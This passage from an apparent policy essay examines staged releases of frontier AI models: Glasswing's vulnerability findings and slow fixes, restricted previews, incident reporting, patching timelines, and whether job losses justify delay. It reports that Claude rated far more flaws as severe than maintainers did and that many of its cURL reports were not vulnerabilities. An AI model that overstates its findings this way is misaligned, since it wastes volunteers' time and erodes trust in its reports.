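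The preview also showed how slowly people fix the flaws a model finds, which no test range had measured. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75, though it was early to judge because the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The later figures are no better. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's count of findings had reached 37,966 and its public ledger listed 217 as fixed, or about 0.6%. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September. The true number of fixes is probably higher. The ledger appears to cover only open-source code, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that it listed 202 fixes when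 Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

Many of the findings are also less serious than Claude rated them. Garrity reports that, of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

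Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Business customers used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start therefore seems to help most when the organisation that receives the report employs people who can fix the problem, whereas a water utility usually has to wait for its suppliers to do it.

In June, Anthropic widened access by adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including energy and healthcare companies, because it expected rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The new organisations had to meet security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

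Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the same class of model, to the public. Its filters pass risky requests to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company judged the filters "robust enough for a general release" (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

Progress on safeguards therefore led to the model's release to everyone while most of the reported flaws were still unfixed. That is defensible if the safeguards hold, but if someone bypasses them, the staged release will have only partly achieved its original purpose of fixing the flaws first.

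Access can also narrow again. US export controls imposed in June took Fable 5 offline for about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic complained that the government's directive didn't specify the security concern (Gulf News, *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*). Without that information, other developers couldn't check their own models for the same problem.

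### GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI gave a preview of the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

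In tests OpenAI ran on the Chromium and Firefox browsers before the preview, Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists two questions for the preview to answer: whether the safeguards prevent misuse, and whether legitimate users can still get their work done. The second is hard to answer in a laboratory, because security staff often make requests that look like an attacker's.

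OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the release followed testing by the government's centre, CAISI, and meetings with OpenAI's technical staff. A White House official denied that the government had given permission or that OpenAI needed any. It is unclear from these accounts which result, if any, would have prolonged the preview. Critics cited in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) object that such an informal system has no published criteria and no way to appeal.

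OpenAI also opposed making this kind of government process the default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders who aren't on the list. The objection is stronger for a long preview than for one of 13 days. A developer could partly address it by choosing early users based on how much damage an attack on them would do, which would put more water and power companies on the list.

### What a preview can't show

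Twenty companies are too few to reveal a rare failure. Suppose that a model causes a serious failure at one company in 1,000 each month. Twenty companies using it for half a month add up to ten company-months, so

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

If a failure occurs about once in every 1,000 company-months, a preview with 20 companies would have to run for more than 12 years (about 3,000 company-months) for a 95% chance that at least one occurs. After a general release to 100,000 companies, about 100 such failures would occur each month.

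The early users are also unusual, because an organisation that passes a security check is more likely than most to notice a model's mistakes. A developer could learn more by choosing some early users at random, but in both of these cases somebody selected or approved them. No employer reorganises its hiring around a two-week preview, so a preview can't show effects on jobs, prices or competitors.

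### Monitoring after release

Wider effects become visible only once a model is in general use. Developers' usage reports show which tasks people give to a model, but most developers decide for themselves what to publish and when.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more of developers that sign it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and logging use in ways that protect privacy. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. If people start using the model in a substantially different way, the developer must repeat its full risk assessment. A vendor might trigger this by letting a model control pumps instead of advising operators, but only if the developer learns of the change.

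The Code's shortest deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days, for disruptions to critical infrastructure. The AI Act's wording covers a "serious and irreversible disruption", which may exclude a town that loses its water for an afternoon. The two days also start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a utility's engineers need three weeks to trace an outage to an AI update, the developer can report as late as day 23, while other utilities keep running the same update. An early report from the operator, before the cause is known, would remove much of that delay.

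The American outages of November 2026 show how hard it can be to establish a cause. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth counted four in six days, at Microsoft, the aviation regulator, US banks and the NSA (NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*). Experts and officials told Reuters that hurried patching of newly found flaws was probably a major factor. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026)).

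But officials have publicly linked only the NSA outage to AI, because the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. Counting all four outages as effects of frontier models would be premature. If patching did cause more of these outages, giving defenders a head start also has a drawback.

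A slow fall in junior hiring involves no incident that would trigger a reporting deadline, so statistical agencies have to check for it on a regular schedule.

### If the threat is to infrastructure

A developer that gets a bad result in an attack test can strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or give defenders early access. Safeguards inconvenience ordinary users the least, but they protect nobody if an attacker can switch to an unprotected rival model. Delaying the release helps only if defenders use the time.

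How much time utilities need depends on how they install fixes. In this invented example, a flaw affects 1,000 utilities, and a patch is ready on the first day. In one version, 10% of the utilities that are still vulnerable install it each week. In the other, each utility must wait for its yearly shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year.

| Head start | Still vulnerable, weekly patching | Still vulnerable, yearly shutdowns |
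|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 81% | 96% |
| 3 months | 25% | 75% |
| 6 months | 6% | 50% |

Two weeks achieve little in either case. Six months would nearly solve the problem for utilities that patch weekly, but open-weight models may have caught up by then. Plants that can't patch need other protection in the meantime, such as disconnecting the vulnerable server from the office network.

Defenders can start with the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck cited by The Straits Times. Nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will choose, but a flaw in a pump controller that anyone can reach from the internet is a more likely target than most.

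It would help to set the condition for wider access before the preview starts. For example, a developer could wait until 90% of the affected utilities have patched or disconnected the vulnerable system, or until four months have passed, whichever comes first. The time limit would prevent a few slow utilities from blocking the release indefinitely, and publishing the target would give the others a reason to hurry.

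### If the expected harm is job loss

Most responses to job loss are outside a developer's control, but it can give early warning. If a new model does well on bookkeeping tasks, telling colleges and labour ministries before release lets them adjust courses and budgets, although the warning will sometimes be wrong.

Employers can also give notice, and US law generally requires those with 100 or more workers to announce a mass layoff 60 days ahead. But the evidence so far points to fewer hires more than to dismissals, and layoff notices don't help graduates when firms advertise fewer junior jobs. Paying firms part of the cost of training junior employees would help these graduates more.

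Taxes can also affect the choice between a person and a model. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a junior bookkeeper with a salary of $50,000 costs at least $53,825. If software that does the same work costs $52,000, the tax alone makes the software cheaper. Cutting the payroll tax for new entrants would make the bookkeeper cheaper again. A tax on AI use would do the same, but it would also raise costs for firms that use AI to help their staff.

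The remaining option is to slow deployment, either by delaying a model or by limiting how quickly firms in certain fields may adopt it.

### Should economic disruption ever hold back a release?

In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and three other researchers organised an open letter on AI and the economy. More than 200 people signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

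The letter warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions ..." towards complementing people. It doesn't ask anyone to delay a model, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, points out that it isn't a policy platform.

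Anton Korinek, one of the organisers and an economist on leave at Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. His argument lends some support to delay because it implies that rapid change is itself harmful, even if the same jobs would disappear eventually.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that AI eliminates 100,000 jobs in a region, and that 20,000 displaced workers a year can find new work:

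| | Jobs disappear over two years | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost per year | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Most people out of work at once | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Total time out of work | 150,000 worker-years | 50,000 worker-years |

The slower change eliminates the same number of jobs but causes only a third as much unemployment. If each worker would have earned $60,000 a year, workers lose $6 billion less in wages.

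However, a slower release also delays the gains. If the gains grow in step with the job losses, spreading the change over four years delays them by an average of one year. A slower release then costs more than it saves if AI's full benefit to the region, before subtracting lost wages, exceeds $6 billion a year. Supporters of delay can reply that the economy still gets the gains eventually, while some workers may never recover their careers. But some gains are also lost permanently if they are delayed, as when a medical treatment comes too late for a patient.

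John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects to steering in general. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, replied that AI needs redirecting because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. His reply supports changing what developers build more than it supports delaying a release, since a delayed model replaces the same workers when it arrives.

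Another objection is that a legislature should decide whose interests to protect. An evaluator who blocks a model to protect bookkeepers also denies small firms cheaper bookkeeping. Evaluators also lack an agreed measure of AI exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they disagreed most about jobs that people commonly consider at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers (Lichtenberg). A model might pass or fail depending on which measure the evaluator picked.

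Supporters of delay can answer that releasing a model is also a choice about who gains and who loses, and that companies currently make it. A legislature could set the goal and let an agency apply it, as many do with central banks and inflation. That would give the agency a mandate, but it would still need a measure that predicts job losses, and measures of exposure to AI don't predict them.

The most practical problem is that if one developer holds back a model while its competitors sell a similar one, bookkeepers gain almost nothing. A national rule for all developers would work better. It would probably protect jobs better than it would prevent cyberattacks, because a bank is unlikely to run its payroll on a banned foreign model, while a criminal will readily use one. But firms abroad could still use the banned model and win customers from domestic firms that can't.

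A middle position is to use economic assessments to inform policy but not to decide whether a model is released. The developer would publish its forecast at release and supply usage data afterwards, and the government would decide in advance what to do if the forecast came true. For instance, if hiring of under-25s in jobs exposed to AI fell by 10% more than in other jobs for two quarters in a row, training subsidies would start automatically. The government wouldn't have to prove that a particular model, or AI in general, was responsible, because young workers would need the help whatever the cause.

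The weakness of this position is that the developer faces no consequences for a bad forecast, and a legislature can publish the numbers and do nothing. It still seems the best option for jobs, because nobody can yet say how many jobs a single release would eliminate, and a delay of a few weeks would give workers little time to retrain. A delay to protect infrastructure is easier to justify because defenders have a specific task to finish, such as patching a controller, and an assessor can check whether they have done it. The same argument could apply to a sudden, preventable economic disruption, such as trading agents all selling at once, if banks or exchanges needed a few months to install limits on them.
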